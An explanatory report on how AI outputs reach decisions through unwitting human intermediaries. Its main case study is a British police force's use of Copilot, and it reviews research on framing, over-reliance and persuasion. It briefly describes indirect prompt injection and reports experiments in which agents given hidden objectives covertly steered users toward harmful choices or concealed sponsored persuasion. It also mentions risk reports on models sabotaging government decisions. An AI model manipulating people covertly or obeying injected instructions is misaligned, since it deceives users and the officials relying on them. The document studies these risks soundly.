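# How AI outputs influence people indirectly, through human intermediaries who do not know they are passing them on

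## What indirect influence through intermediaries is

An AI system can affect people who never use it, through the people and programs that use it and repeat its output. Suppose a county transport office has a forty-page inspection file on a footbridge, and an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise it. The summary includes the sentence "inspectors recommended closure". No inspector recommended that, though one of them, years ago, wanted the county to monitor a hairline crack. The analyst copies the sentence into a memo under her own name, and her director reads the memo and closes the bridge. The director has never used the assistant and may not know that the office has one.

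A *hop* is one transfer of a claim, a stance or an instruction from one person or system to the next. Hops are counted from the AI's direct reader, so assistant to analyst is hop one and analyst to director is hop two. The analyst is an *intermediary*, a person or system that receives content and passes it on in some form. She is also *unwitting*, which means that she doesn't know where the content came from or doesn't know what purpose it serves. She knows she used an assistant, but she thinks the recommendation came from the inspectors when it began with the assistant. If a building firm had slipped praise of itself into the file and the summary had repeated it, she wouldn't have known the purpose of that praise either. The *provenance* of a piece of content is the record of where it came from and what people or systems did to it on the way. That record could correct her mistake, but her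 memo doesn't include one.

Two quantities describe how far such a claim spreads. *Fan-out* is the average number of new recipients each intermediary reaches. *Retention* is the share of an effect, or of a text's content, that survives one hop. Suppose the director forwards the memo to six district engineers, and each changes their mind half as much as the director did. Fan-out at that hop is six and retention is one half. The engineers' combined change of mind is three times the director's, so an effect can weaken from person to person and still grow in total.

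### Four common chains

In the footbridge example, the AI's output goes to one person, who passes it on to another. The same happened in the West Midlands Police case, in which a football match that an AI assistant had invented reached an official intelligence report. In such chains, the first reader could notice an error by opening the file, but the second would have to ask the first about it.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants discuss a social issue with a chatbot and then discuss the same issue by text with a human partner. Among participants whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot stayed balanced, even though participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot least. The chatbots also affected how participants talked to their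 human partners. Those whose chatbot had always agreed with them used agreeing expressions in 49% of their exchanges with the partner, compared with 31% for those whose chatbot had always disagreed. These results show how the chatbot influenced its user and how the user then talked to the partner, but not whether the partner's opinion changed.

A person may also carry one assistant's output to another assistant. For example, someone asks one assistant to draft a project plan, then pastes the plan into a second and tells it to get to work. The second assistant treats the plan as the user's own words and gives it the same authority, and the text may contain no sign that a machine wrote it. In that case only the user can tell the second assistant where the plan came from, and only if they still remember which paragraphs they didn't write.

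In other chains, a campaign, a company or an attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, and the text influences the answer the system gives its user. Whoever planted the text knows its origin, but the user may not be able to tell from the answer alone. If the answer lists sources, the user could find the origin by comparing them with the answer.

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) shows that online comments can shift a model's verdict while leaving little trace in its written reasons. For 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials, the researchers gave three commercial language models official evidence and asked whether voters should recall each official. They then added ten real comments from the social network Threads, heavily weighted towards recall. On a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (for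 it), the average verdict moved from −0.18 to −0.01. Yet only 4.9% of the models' written reasons repeated any claim from the comments, according to another model acting as judge. Verdicts also shifted when the reasons repeated none of the claims. The reasons did become somewhat more negative in tone, but that gives a reader little evidence of the comments' influence.

The remaining chain runs from AI to AI to person, as when one program searches, another summarizes the results, and a person reads the summary. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of thirty specialists, points out that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the event that mattered happened earlier, in a retrieval step or a delegated subtask. Someone else may control the logs that would reveal it. The person at the end of such a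 chain is worse placed than the transport director, who can at least ask an analyst. These chains can distort information even without an attacker. In a small experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), 100 BuzzFeed news articles became less factually accurate as AI repeatedly rewrote them.

### What travels, and how it starts

The bridge memo passed on a false fact, which anyone with the file could find in about an hour. A slant is harder to catch because every sentence can be true. For example, a summary might spend four sentences on the crack and only half a sentence on the repair that fixed it. The director may well close the bridge after reading that summary too.

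An instruction, by contrast, affects what the recipient does next and doesn't have to assert anything. People often pass instructions along ("the inspectors want this shut by Friday"), and AI systems can pick them up from whatever they read. In *indirect prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. This is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which words to obey.

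Any of these can start as an error, a bias nobody chose, or someone's deliberate aim. The invented recommendation to close the bridge was an error. The clearest evidence of bias comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, in which Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to draft or polish social media posts on contested topics. Although told to preserve the voice and meaning of the original, the models tilted the posts, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. The tilt correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, but not on every topic. The two pointed in opposite directions on atheism, where the models expressed a favourable opinion but edited posts the other way. A model's stated opinions are therefore a poor guide to how it will change someone else's text.

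A deliberate aim may belong to an attacker, to the *operator* (the company that deploys the model) or conceivably to the model itself. An operator's aim can be hard to distinguish from bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a feature on the platform X through which the model Grok adds context to users' posts. They ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice, and found that Grok's context supported the pro-life posts more often, by about 24 percentage points. They traced the gap to one guideline, in which X tells the model to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Somebody at X wrote the line on purpose, but an audit of outputs can't show whether anybody there wanted a tilt on abortion.

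AI outputs can influence people through intermediaries without anyone intending it. The memo would read the same, and the bridge would close, whether the sentence came from an error, a bias from training, or a rival contractor's attack. The origin matters for the remedy and for what to expect next. An error may never recur, a bias will recur in the same direction, and an attacker who fails will try something else.

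Claims that a model has an aim of its own need particular care, because evidence that a route works is easy to mistake for evidence that a model would choose it unprompted. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user, and describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that fits this definition. They gave conversational agents hidden objectives, and the agents steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. Because the researchers supplied the objectives, the experiment shows what agents can do with a hidden objective, but not whether they would form one themselves. Hsu and colleagues likewise chose the comments that their models read.

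AI developers treat the unprompted version as a possibility. Anthropic listed "Decision sabotage within major governments" among eight pathways to serious harm in one of its risk reports, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, finds a similar item in the company's August 2026 report. Officials who repeat a model's advice to a minister would be natural intermediaries for such sabotage. But these lists record hazards the company has considered, and they are not evidence that a model has ever influenced a government this way.

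### The two-step flow of communication

Sociologists were studying second-hand influence long before AI assistants existed. During the American presidential campaign of 1940, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town, hoping to observe them changing their minds. Few did. Katz (2022) recalls in *His Master's Voice* that those who did credited other people as often as they credited radio or newspapers. These other people seemed to follow politics in the media more closely than the voters they influenced. This led to the hypothesis of the *two-step flow*, in which ideas go from the media to attentive people, called "opinion leaders", and from them to the less attentive.

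The evidence at that stage was thin because it relied on people's descriptions of themselves as givers or takers of influence. To get better evidence, researchers for the study behind Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* (1955) interviewed more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, about food, fashion, films and politics, asked for the names and addresses of the people they had talked with, and interviewed those people too. This round of studies showed that who leads depends on the subject. Young women led older women in fashion, and husbands influenced wives in politics.

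Later work used pharmacies' prescription records to track which doctors in four Midwestern towns adopted a new antibiotic, and when. Doctors first heard about the drug from the company's representative, then traded opinions with colleagues, and found confirmation in a journal article. A doctor's decision to prescribe thus had several sources, and the most recent wasn't necessarily the decisive one. Katz had already concluded in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) that the research largely supported the hypothesis, with many refinements.

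Some of the refinements corrected the original model. Looking back, Katz concedes that two steps are probably too few, that influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors, that most people both give it and take it, and that some belong to no network at all. Communication on social media fits the two-step model even less closely. *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) describes people who get information straight from the source, others who get it through an opinion leader in the traditional way, and others who get it through longer paths with several kinds of go-between.

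The basic observation that a medium reaches beyond its own audience has held up. The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde had made it in the 1890s, when he wrote that people who never read newspapers, but who talk to people who do, are "forced to follow the groove of their borrowed thoughts". The transport director is in the same position with respect to the assistant.

### What changes when the source is an AI

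The most obvious change is volume. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and any of them could be the first to pass an output on. Editors can't read that much output before it goes out. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) says that AI systems personalise and select medical advice faster than anyone can review it, so small inaccuracies and outdated guidance can spread as "error at scale". Volume probably matters more because it increases the number of readers than because it increases how much text each reader sees. When Hsu and colleagues raised the number of planted comments from ten to fifty or a hundred, the models' verdicts moved no further, although choosing comments with a more extreme tone did move them further.

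A single model also advises many people at once. Two analysts in different offices who give the same file to the same assistant may well make the same mistake, whereas two newspapers that get a story wrong usually do so in different ways because they have different reporters. The analysts' director sees two memos that agree and feels reassured. This is *circular reporting*, in which one source reaches a reader by several routes and the reader mistakes it for independent confirmation. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families, and suggest that this is because the models learned from much the same internet text. Using a different assistant for the second memo therefore helps less than one would hope, at least with slant.

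An AI source also has no visible author. Readers can see which newspaper an article comes from and, if they know its politics, discount what they read there. A sentence from an assistant reaches the director under the analyst's name, so the director judges it by what he thinks of the analyst. Intelligence services work hard to create this effect, a practice known as information laundering, but the analyst created it unintentionally by copying and pasting. A newspaper article also stays in an archive, where everyone can read the same text. The assistant wrote its summary once, for one reader. If the analyst closed the window without saving it, a director trying to trace the recommendation will find only the memo and the file the assistant summarized, which doesn't contain the recommendation.

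## Cases in which AI output reached decisions through officials and professionals

The best-documented case involves a British police force. When the football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, Maccabi's supporters were banned on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. Some of the material the force used to justify the ban came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Two public inquiries have since examined the force's papers. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, gave the Home Secretary his preliminary findings in January in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, followed in February with *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Together they obtained emails, letters and recordings of meetings, so individual claims can be traced from one person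 to the next.

### The match that never took place

British police run large operations through a gold commander, who sets the strategy, and a silver commander, who turns it into a plan. In early September 2025 the force was still planning to host Maccabi's supporters, and an intelligence manager wanted to know when the club had last played in the United Kingdom. Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, described what followed in a letter to the MPs. The manager asked Copilot on 5 September and emailed the results to the silver commander the same day. The silver commander noted them in his plan, and the manager also presented them at the first gold meeting on 17 September.

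Copilot's answer cited a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. The match had been in the force's planning for seven weeks when the silver commander put it into a written report for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a body of council officials, councillors, police and others that advises the city council on safety at sports grounds. The claim thus passed from the intelligence manager (hop one) to the silver commander (hop two) and then to the advisory group (hop three). It is unclear whether the silver commander knew that the match came from an AI assistant, but the advisory group received it as an ordinary sentence in a police document.

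A football officer had looked for earlier Maccabi fixtures in the intelligence system that British football police share, found nothing, and turned to Google. The empty result should have raised doubts. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, later confirmed to MPs that the system held nothing on Maccabi's visits because nobody had recorded any incidents at them. Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, asked whether that wasn't the answer. The empty record suggested that the earlier visits had passed without incident, but the force treated it as missing information.

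### The denials

MPs asked about AI at two hearings. At the first, on 1 December, Guildford conceded that the West Ham match was wrong but blamed "social media scraping". When Kohler suggested an AI search, Guildford replied "No, not at all", and said the error had made no material difference to the document (transcript published by the UK Parliament). At the second, on 6 January 2026, he said "We do not use AI" and that an officer had googled the fixture. His assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, added that "AI was not used" (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

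Guildford says he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January, three days after that hearing, and he corrected his evidence in writing on 12 January. In the meantime, someone in the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination".

The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. Nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, and whoever knew about it did not at first tell him. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out after MPs had raised the question in December. The denial had therefore reached Parliament in much the same way as the match had reached the advisory group, through a senior officer who repeated what subordinates had told him and did not ask how they knew.

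### Whether the AI error caused the ban

The invented match is unlikely to have caused the ban, because the advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October and received the written report containing the match on 24 October. Many accounts nonetheless treat it as a cause. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the decision in its headline. Dame Karen Bradley, the committee's chair, told the Commons on 26 February that the force had cited the match as one of its reasons (Hansard, *Thursday 26th February 2026*, 2026).

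| Date (2025) | Communication | Invented match | Inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Email to the silver commander | Yes | None reported |
| 17 September | First gold meeting | Yes | None reported |
| 7 October | Oral briefing to the advisory group | No | One slip, about burned flags |
| 10 October | Gold commander's letter to the group's chair | None reported | Yes, some from an AI search |
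| 16 October | Oral briefing; the group decides on the ban | No | No |
| 24 October | Written report to the group | Yes | Yes, partly AI-generated |

The commanders had known of the match since September, so it could still have influenced the police before they made their recommendation. Cooke points out that the inaccuracies in the later report would have been in their minds when they chose to recommend a ban. But O'Hara told the MPs that the force was still expecting to receive Maccabi's supporters when the gold meeting heard about the match. Roberts, who had reviewed the force's decision, said the force changed its mind after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October. The match was also a very weak reason to ban anyone, since the sentence Cooke quotes from the report mentions no trouble at it, only that it took place.

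The case that the report of 24 October influenced a decision is stronger. After the Prime Minister publicly called the ban wrong, the group met again, and its chair said it would treat the report as the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The group kept the ban. In August the IOPC (2026), the independent watchdog that investigates police conduct, wrote that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the decision. That is wrong about the original decision but could be true of the second. However, nobody has shown that the match swayed any member of the group. Bradley also told the Commons that Maccabi did not take up its tickets, so the second decision may not have affected who was in the stadium.

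### The claims about Amsterdam

The AI's more plausible contribution concerns a real match, which Maccabi played against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. There was serious disorder around the game. West Midlands Police told the advisory group that Maccabi's supporters were largely responsible, and Roberts called the Dutch account of that night the "tipping point" for the ban.

The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam "originated from a query to Microsoft Copilot AI". It also established that the advisory group received some of this material before deciding on the ban. On 9 October the group's chair, who had met resistance to the idea of a ban, asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander's reply the next day included questionable information about Amsterdam, some of it from an AI search. The committee's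 examples include the claims that 2,000 Dutch officers had been on duty, that "people were thrown into the river", and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The group decided on the ban six days after the reply.

AI-derived claims therefore reached the chair of the deciding body in time to affect the decision. It is much less clear which claims these were. The committee does not match individual sentences to the Copilot query, and the force's records attribute the figure of 2,000 officers to the Dutch police. Guildford testified that the Dutch commanders had also described people being thrown into the river. The Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors almost the opposite: one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, and pro-Palestinian demonstrators had apparently thrown him in.

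The river story may have come from a misheard conversation, from Copilot, or from both. The chief inspector's handwritten notes of the Dutch call could have settled the question, but he did not keep them after turning them into an email eight days later, and nobody recorded the call. If the story came from both, the two sources would have seemed to confirm each other, giving the officers good reason to believe something false.

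People introduced other errors without AI. According to the written report, 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told Cooke the true number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford instead said the silver commander had estimated how many officers several days of disorder would require. Nobody checked the estimate with Amsterdam. Members of the advisory group could not have told from the report which claims came from a Dutch commander, which from Copilot and which from a colleague's estimate.

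Cooke attributes the whole pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe whatever fits a view one already holds, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. All except the West Ham match make the disorder in Amsterdam, or the part Maccabi's supporters played in it, look worse than it was. The force had also received high-confidence intelligence in early September that people in Birmingham were talking of arming themselves against the visitors. Bradley told the Commons that the police did not pass this on to the advisory group.

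Copilot probably supplied supporting detail for a recommendation that the force had reached on other grounds. The force changed its mind after the Dutch call, already preferred a ban at the meeting of 7 October, and sent the AI-derived claims three days later because the chair wanted more reasons. The date of the West Ham search is public, but the date of the Amsterdam query is not, and it could change this assessment. If somebody ran that query before 1 October, Copilot's version of events may have shaped how the officers interpreted the Dutch account.

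The Amsterdam claims also spread further than the claim about the match. Senior officers repeated them to the advisory group and then to Parliament. An officer told Cooke that the force had drawn its main messages to the media from the silver commander's report, so some of the report's errors reached the public as police statements. An AI-derived claim could have passed through a researcher, a commander and a press office before reaching a newspaper reader.

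### The checks that nobody made

One telephone call to the Metropolitan Police would have shown that the West Ham match never took place. The force would have had to police it, but nobody rang them, as Bradley told the Commons. Guildford told the December hearing that the item was irrelevant to the document. That may be true, but an officer who thought it irrelevant would have had no reason to include it.

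The force also had an intelligence unit to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the information in the written report had never gone through it, and that the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The force consulted only the Dutch police about Maccabi's record abroad, although the club had played more recently in other countries.

The advisory group was the last body that could have caught the errors. Its chair asked for a clearer rationale and later for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The committee still thought the group had challenged the police too little, given that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. But such groups exist to take specialist advice from their members, and Cooke noted that the police had sent an unusually large number of officers to the meetings,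 and unusually senior ones. He thought the force argued its case so strongly that the group had little choice but to accept it. The request for a clearer rationale made things worse, because the police answered it with material less accurate than their first oral briefing.

The IOPC has yet to decide whether anyone has a case to answer. In August 2026 it notified Guildford, who had retired, a senior officer and a member of staff that it was investigating them for possible gross misconduct. It told two more senior officers that they might face lesser charges. The member of staff is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommends that chief constables put quality checks around any intelligence product made with AI and that members of advisory groups declare when they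 have used AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). West Midlands Police says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

### Consultants, lawyers and a judge

Most of the other known cases involve references to things that do not exist. In 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a plan for recruiting and keeping health workers, for which it had paid the consultancy Deloitte about 1.6 million Canadian dollars. That November *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were false, and that some credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and that it stood by the recommendations. The false references passed from the tool to the consultants, and from them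 to the government, but they probably did not affect what the province did. If Deloitte's account is right, the consultants made the recommendations first and then added the references to support them, much as the police added claims about Amsterdam to support a preference they already had.

In the American state of Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The order refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce. Her former husband's lawyer had drafted it, a common practice in American courts. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw the order out and fined the lawyer 2,500 dollars. The appeals judges could not be certain that AI was the source of the invented cases, though they thought the errors suggested it. If it was, the cases passed from the tool to the lawyer and then to the judge, who acted on them at hop two. The effect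 reached the woman at hop three and lasted until she appealed.

In an English case from the same year, AI output passed through one more person before reaching the court. In a claim against a Qatari bank, a solicitor filed documents that cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The High Court, which dealt with the matter in *Ayinde* (2025), learned that the solicitor had taken the research from his client, who had used AI tools among other sources. This reversed the usual arrangement, since clients normally rely on their solicitors for the law. The judge who received the documents noticed the problem before the false citations led to a decision.

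How far AI output travels is thus only loosely related to how much harm it does. The Georgia citations did their damage at the second hop because the person there had the power to make an order and made one without looking them up. The English citations went further, but the person at the third hop checked them, so they did the other side no harm apart from the cost of dealing with them.

### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

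These cases came to light because each referred to something that anyone could look up, such as a judgment, a journal article or a football match. A reader who couldn't find it could tell that something was wrong without understanding the subject or knowing that an AI was involved. Similar cases continued into 2026, when a US health department policy on teen pregnancy cited nonexistent sources and an English prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent.

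A slanted summary can't be tested this way. If Copilot had given the intelligence manager an accurate but lopsided paragraph about Amsterdam, the paragraph could have pushed the force in the same direction as the false claims did. Kohler would have had no fictitious match to ask about, and the use of Copilot might never have become known.

In the West Midlands case, one call would have exposed the match, but Cooke's inspectors collected about 200 documents, held 20 interviews and questioned the Dutch commanders to establish that the force's account of Amsterdam was unbalanced. Even then, neither inquiry could publicly say how much of the imbalance came from Copilot and how much from the officers. Few summaries will receive such scrutiny, but this one did because the Prime Minister had objected to the ban and a newspaper had obtained the report. The same errors in a risk assessment for an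 ordinary fixture would probably have gone uncorrected.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found tilted posts, and Hsu and colleagues found shifted verdicts, which gives some reason to think that slant is common. Neither experiment involved officials making real decisions, so they can't supply the missing count. But they make it unsafe to infer from a list of known cases that invention is the usual way AI misleads institutions, because such a list mostly records the errors that are easiest to prove.

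Publicity also distorts which causes people see in the known cases. An invented football match makes a better story than a commander's bad estimate or a discarded notebook, so people tend to treat it as the cause of whatever happened next. AI output therefore probably reaches decisions more often than the known cases suggest, but accounts of the most famous case exaggerate the effect of the AI's most conspicuous error.

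## Why the first reader accepts and repeats what an AI says

When a first reader, such as the West Midlands intelligence manager, passes on an AI's answer, the model has already selected and reworded the material in it, and the reader may change it further. Researchers have mostly studied the model's changes and the reader's changes separately, and mostly with people who did not have to write a report.

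### What a summary does to its source

Anyone who summarises a document must leave things out and choose words for what remains. Researchers call the slant that can result *framing*.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) estimated how often models change the tone of what they summarise. Four models summarised 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases on average, ranging from 14.5% for one model on the reviews to 34.5% for another. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. In the news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, which made bad news sound milder, and less than 1% of each model's summaries switched between positive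 and negative.

A changed label doesn't always mean a bad summary. In one of the researchers' examples, a review of a Samsung tablet opens with praise but ends with the reviewer returning the tablet. The labelling model classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but many shoppers would say the summary captured the main point. One in five is therefore a fair estimate of how often the overall tone shifts, but probably overstates how often a summary misleads. The researchers also didn't test whether reading the summaries changed people's decisions.

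They did check whether summaries favoured the opening of a text, by measuring how close each summary was in meaning to each third of the original. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle. Telling a model to cover everything and keep the tone didn't reliably help. When one Llama model summarised reviews, the rate of tone changes was about the same without this instruction (14.5%) as with it (15.2%), and the share of summaries that favoured the opening rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

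Human summaries have a slant too, so it is useful to compare models with people. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) analysed 15,499 summaries of BBC news articles from 27 systems, alongside human summaries of the same articles. In one case, the human writer reported that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a system wrote that "a growing scandal" had hit the country. Three language models labelled each summary as framed or neutral by vote. The researchers adjusted the results using 320 summaries labelled by an expert, because the expert disagreed with about a fifth of the "framed" labels and found framing in 16% of the summaries the models had labelled neutral.

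By this measure, human writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Larger models often exceeded both figures, and in politics nearly all of them did. Extra training on this kind of summary made models frame stories less often. A director who reads an AI assistant's summary instead of a colleague's is therefore replacing one slant with another that is probably somewhat stronger. The models in both studies are several generations old, and newer ones could be better or worse.

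### Following advice that is wrong

People often follow automated advice when it is wrong and they could have done better alone, which psychologists call *over-reliance*. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, demonstrated this with a task easy enough to do without help. Participants were asked to imagine that grids of dark and light cells were patients' tissue samples, and to decide which colour was more common. Some also saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which were always right except on samples with a particular 60/40 split, where they were always wrong. In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misjudged 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those working alone. Of those with the AI, 58% said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its advice.

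The researchers then switched the AI off. Its former users still misjudged 18% of the same kind of sample, compared with 5% among people who had never had its help. They also leaned the AI's way on evenly split samples, on which it had never advised them. In a further experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed. Another group in that experiment did the task alone first, with an error rate of 7%. Their error rate also rose to 37% when the AI's advice appeared, so having recently done the task well without help did not protect them.

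In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a similar carry-over in a less clear-cut task. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but a first set of 50 people called 53% of them sad. An image classifier trained on those people's answers labelled 65% sad. It apparently exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent and favouring the more common one improved its score. New participants then did the task alongside the classifier, judging each group before they saw its answer. They called 49.9% of groups sad at the start and 61.4% by the last round. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift, and working with an accurate AI improved people's judgement.

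In both sets of experiments, the later test came within the same session, so the results don't show how long an acquired bias lasts. But there is some evidence from real work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

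In that paper, Vicente and Matute mainly tested a remedy. They repeated the tissue task and showed some participants a short warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning cut errors by about 40% while the AI was on and by about half after the researchers switched it off. In a further experiment, though, people with both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people with no AI. Participants who got no warning showed the bias again, which supports the 2023 result, but a replication by the same researchers with the same task is weaker evidence than one by others.

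Participants who received no warning were also good judges of the AI's overall reliability. In one experiment they estimated its error rate at 22% on average, when the true rate was 17%, yet they followed its bad advice more than anyone else. Knowing how often a tool is wrong doesn't help people much unless they can also tell which of its answers are wrong.

If an acquired bias persists at work, a person could pass on an AI's slant in a document written without AI. The transport analyst might read a dozen of the assistant's summaries that overemphasize cracks, then write the thirteenth herself in the same way. A perfect record of which text came from the assistant would show nothing wrong with her summary.

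### Detail, confidence and misreading

Some answers are more convincing than others. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions on a 100-point slider, read an AI's response, and rated them again. Some responses gave one fact and one source, while others gave several of each, with statistics. The researchers also varied the tone, using hedges such as "might" in some responses, assurances such as "without a doubt" in others, and neither in the rest.

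Plain responses moved people an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. Extra detail added nearly 4 points. Plain responses were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, but emphatic ones had no clear advantage. The model left out hedges unless the researchers asked for them, so its default tone was also the most persuasive, and an assistant can persuade people without anyone setting it up to do so.

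The AI's answers to the factual claims were always correct, so people were right to move towards them, and doing so raised their accuracy from 63% to 80%. The experiment shows what makes an answer convincing, but it did not test how well readers resist a false one.

It also found that participants misidentified which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of cases, even though they had just read its response. This kind of error has nothing to do with the model. Someone who makes it at work could tell a colleague the opposite of what the assistant wrote and sincerely cite the assistant as the source.

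### Forgetting whose idea it was

A reader who remembers that a claim came from an AI can at least say so. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember this. Their 184 participants thought up solutions to problems such as ocean plastic waste, described each solution in a few keywords, and then wrote a sentence about it. They did some of this alone and some with a chatbot. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked where each idea and its wording had come from.

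When participants had done everything themselves, they correctly identified the source of the idea 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right only 37.7% of the time, though guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. They usually remembered the chatbot's idea as their own. Their average confidence in these answers was 80 out of 100, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

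When the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence, accuracy was much better, at 79.3%, probably because the test showed participants only the sentence and many said they had judged by its style. Someone who recognised their own phrasing would conclude that the idea was theirs too. The wording of documents at work can mislead people in the same way. An analyst who rewrites an AI assistant's point in her own words may be more likely to forget where it came from than one who pastes it in, even though rewriting seems more responsible.

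The participants produced forty ideas in one sitting and had no reason to keep track of them, so a professional would probably be better at remembering where one important finding came from. Still, some courts and journals ask people to declare their use of AI months after the work, when an honest answer could easily be wrong.

### How far an AI can persuade someone directly

When researchers instruct an AI to persuade, it can outperform very skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the British public rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had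 chosen the policies and the researchers had paid them to prepare. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding about detail. It also matters for office work, where people ask an assistant for a full briefing and set no such limits.

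Covert persuasion can work too, at least on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly designated a fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it to receive. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book under each kind of promotion. The detection score is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

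| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels changed people's choices so little that the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the intent reduced the chatbot's success by a third, but its users still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as people using the search engine, and only 14.6% of the chatbot's users noticed any bias. However, choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision, and people may be more careful with one they have to defend.

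### The eight-week field experiment

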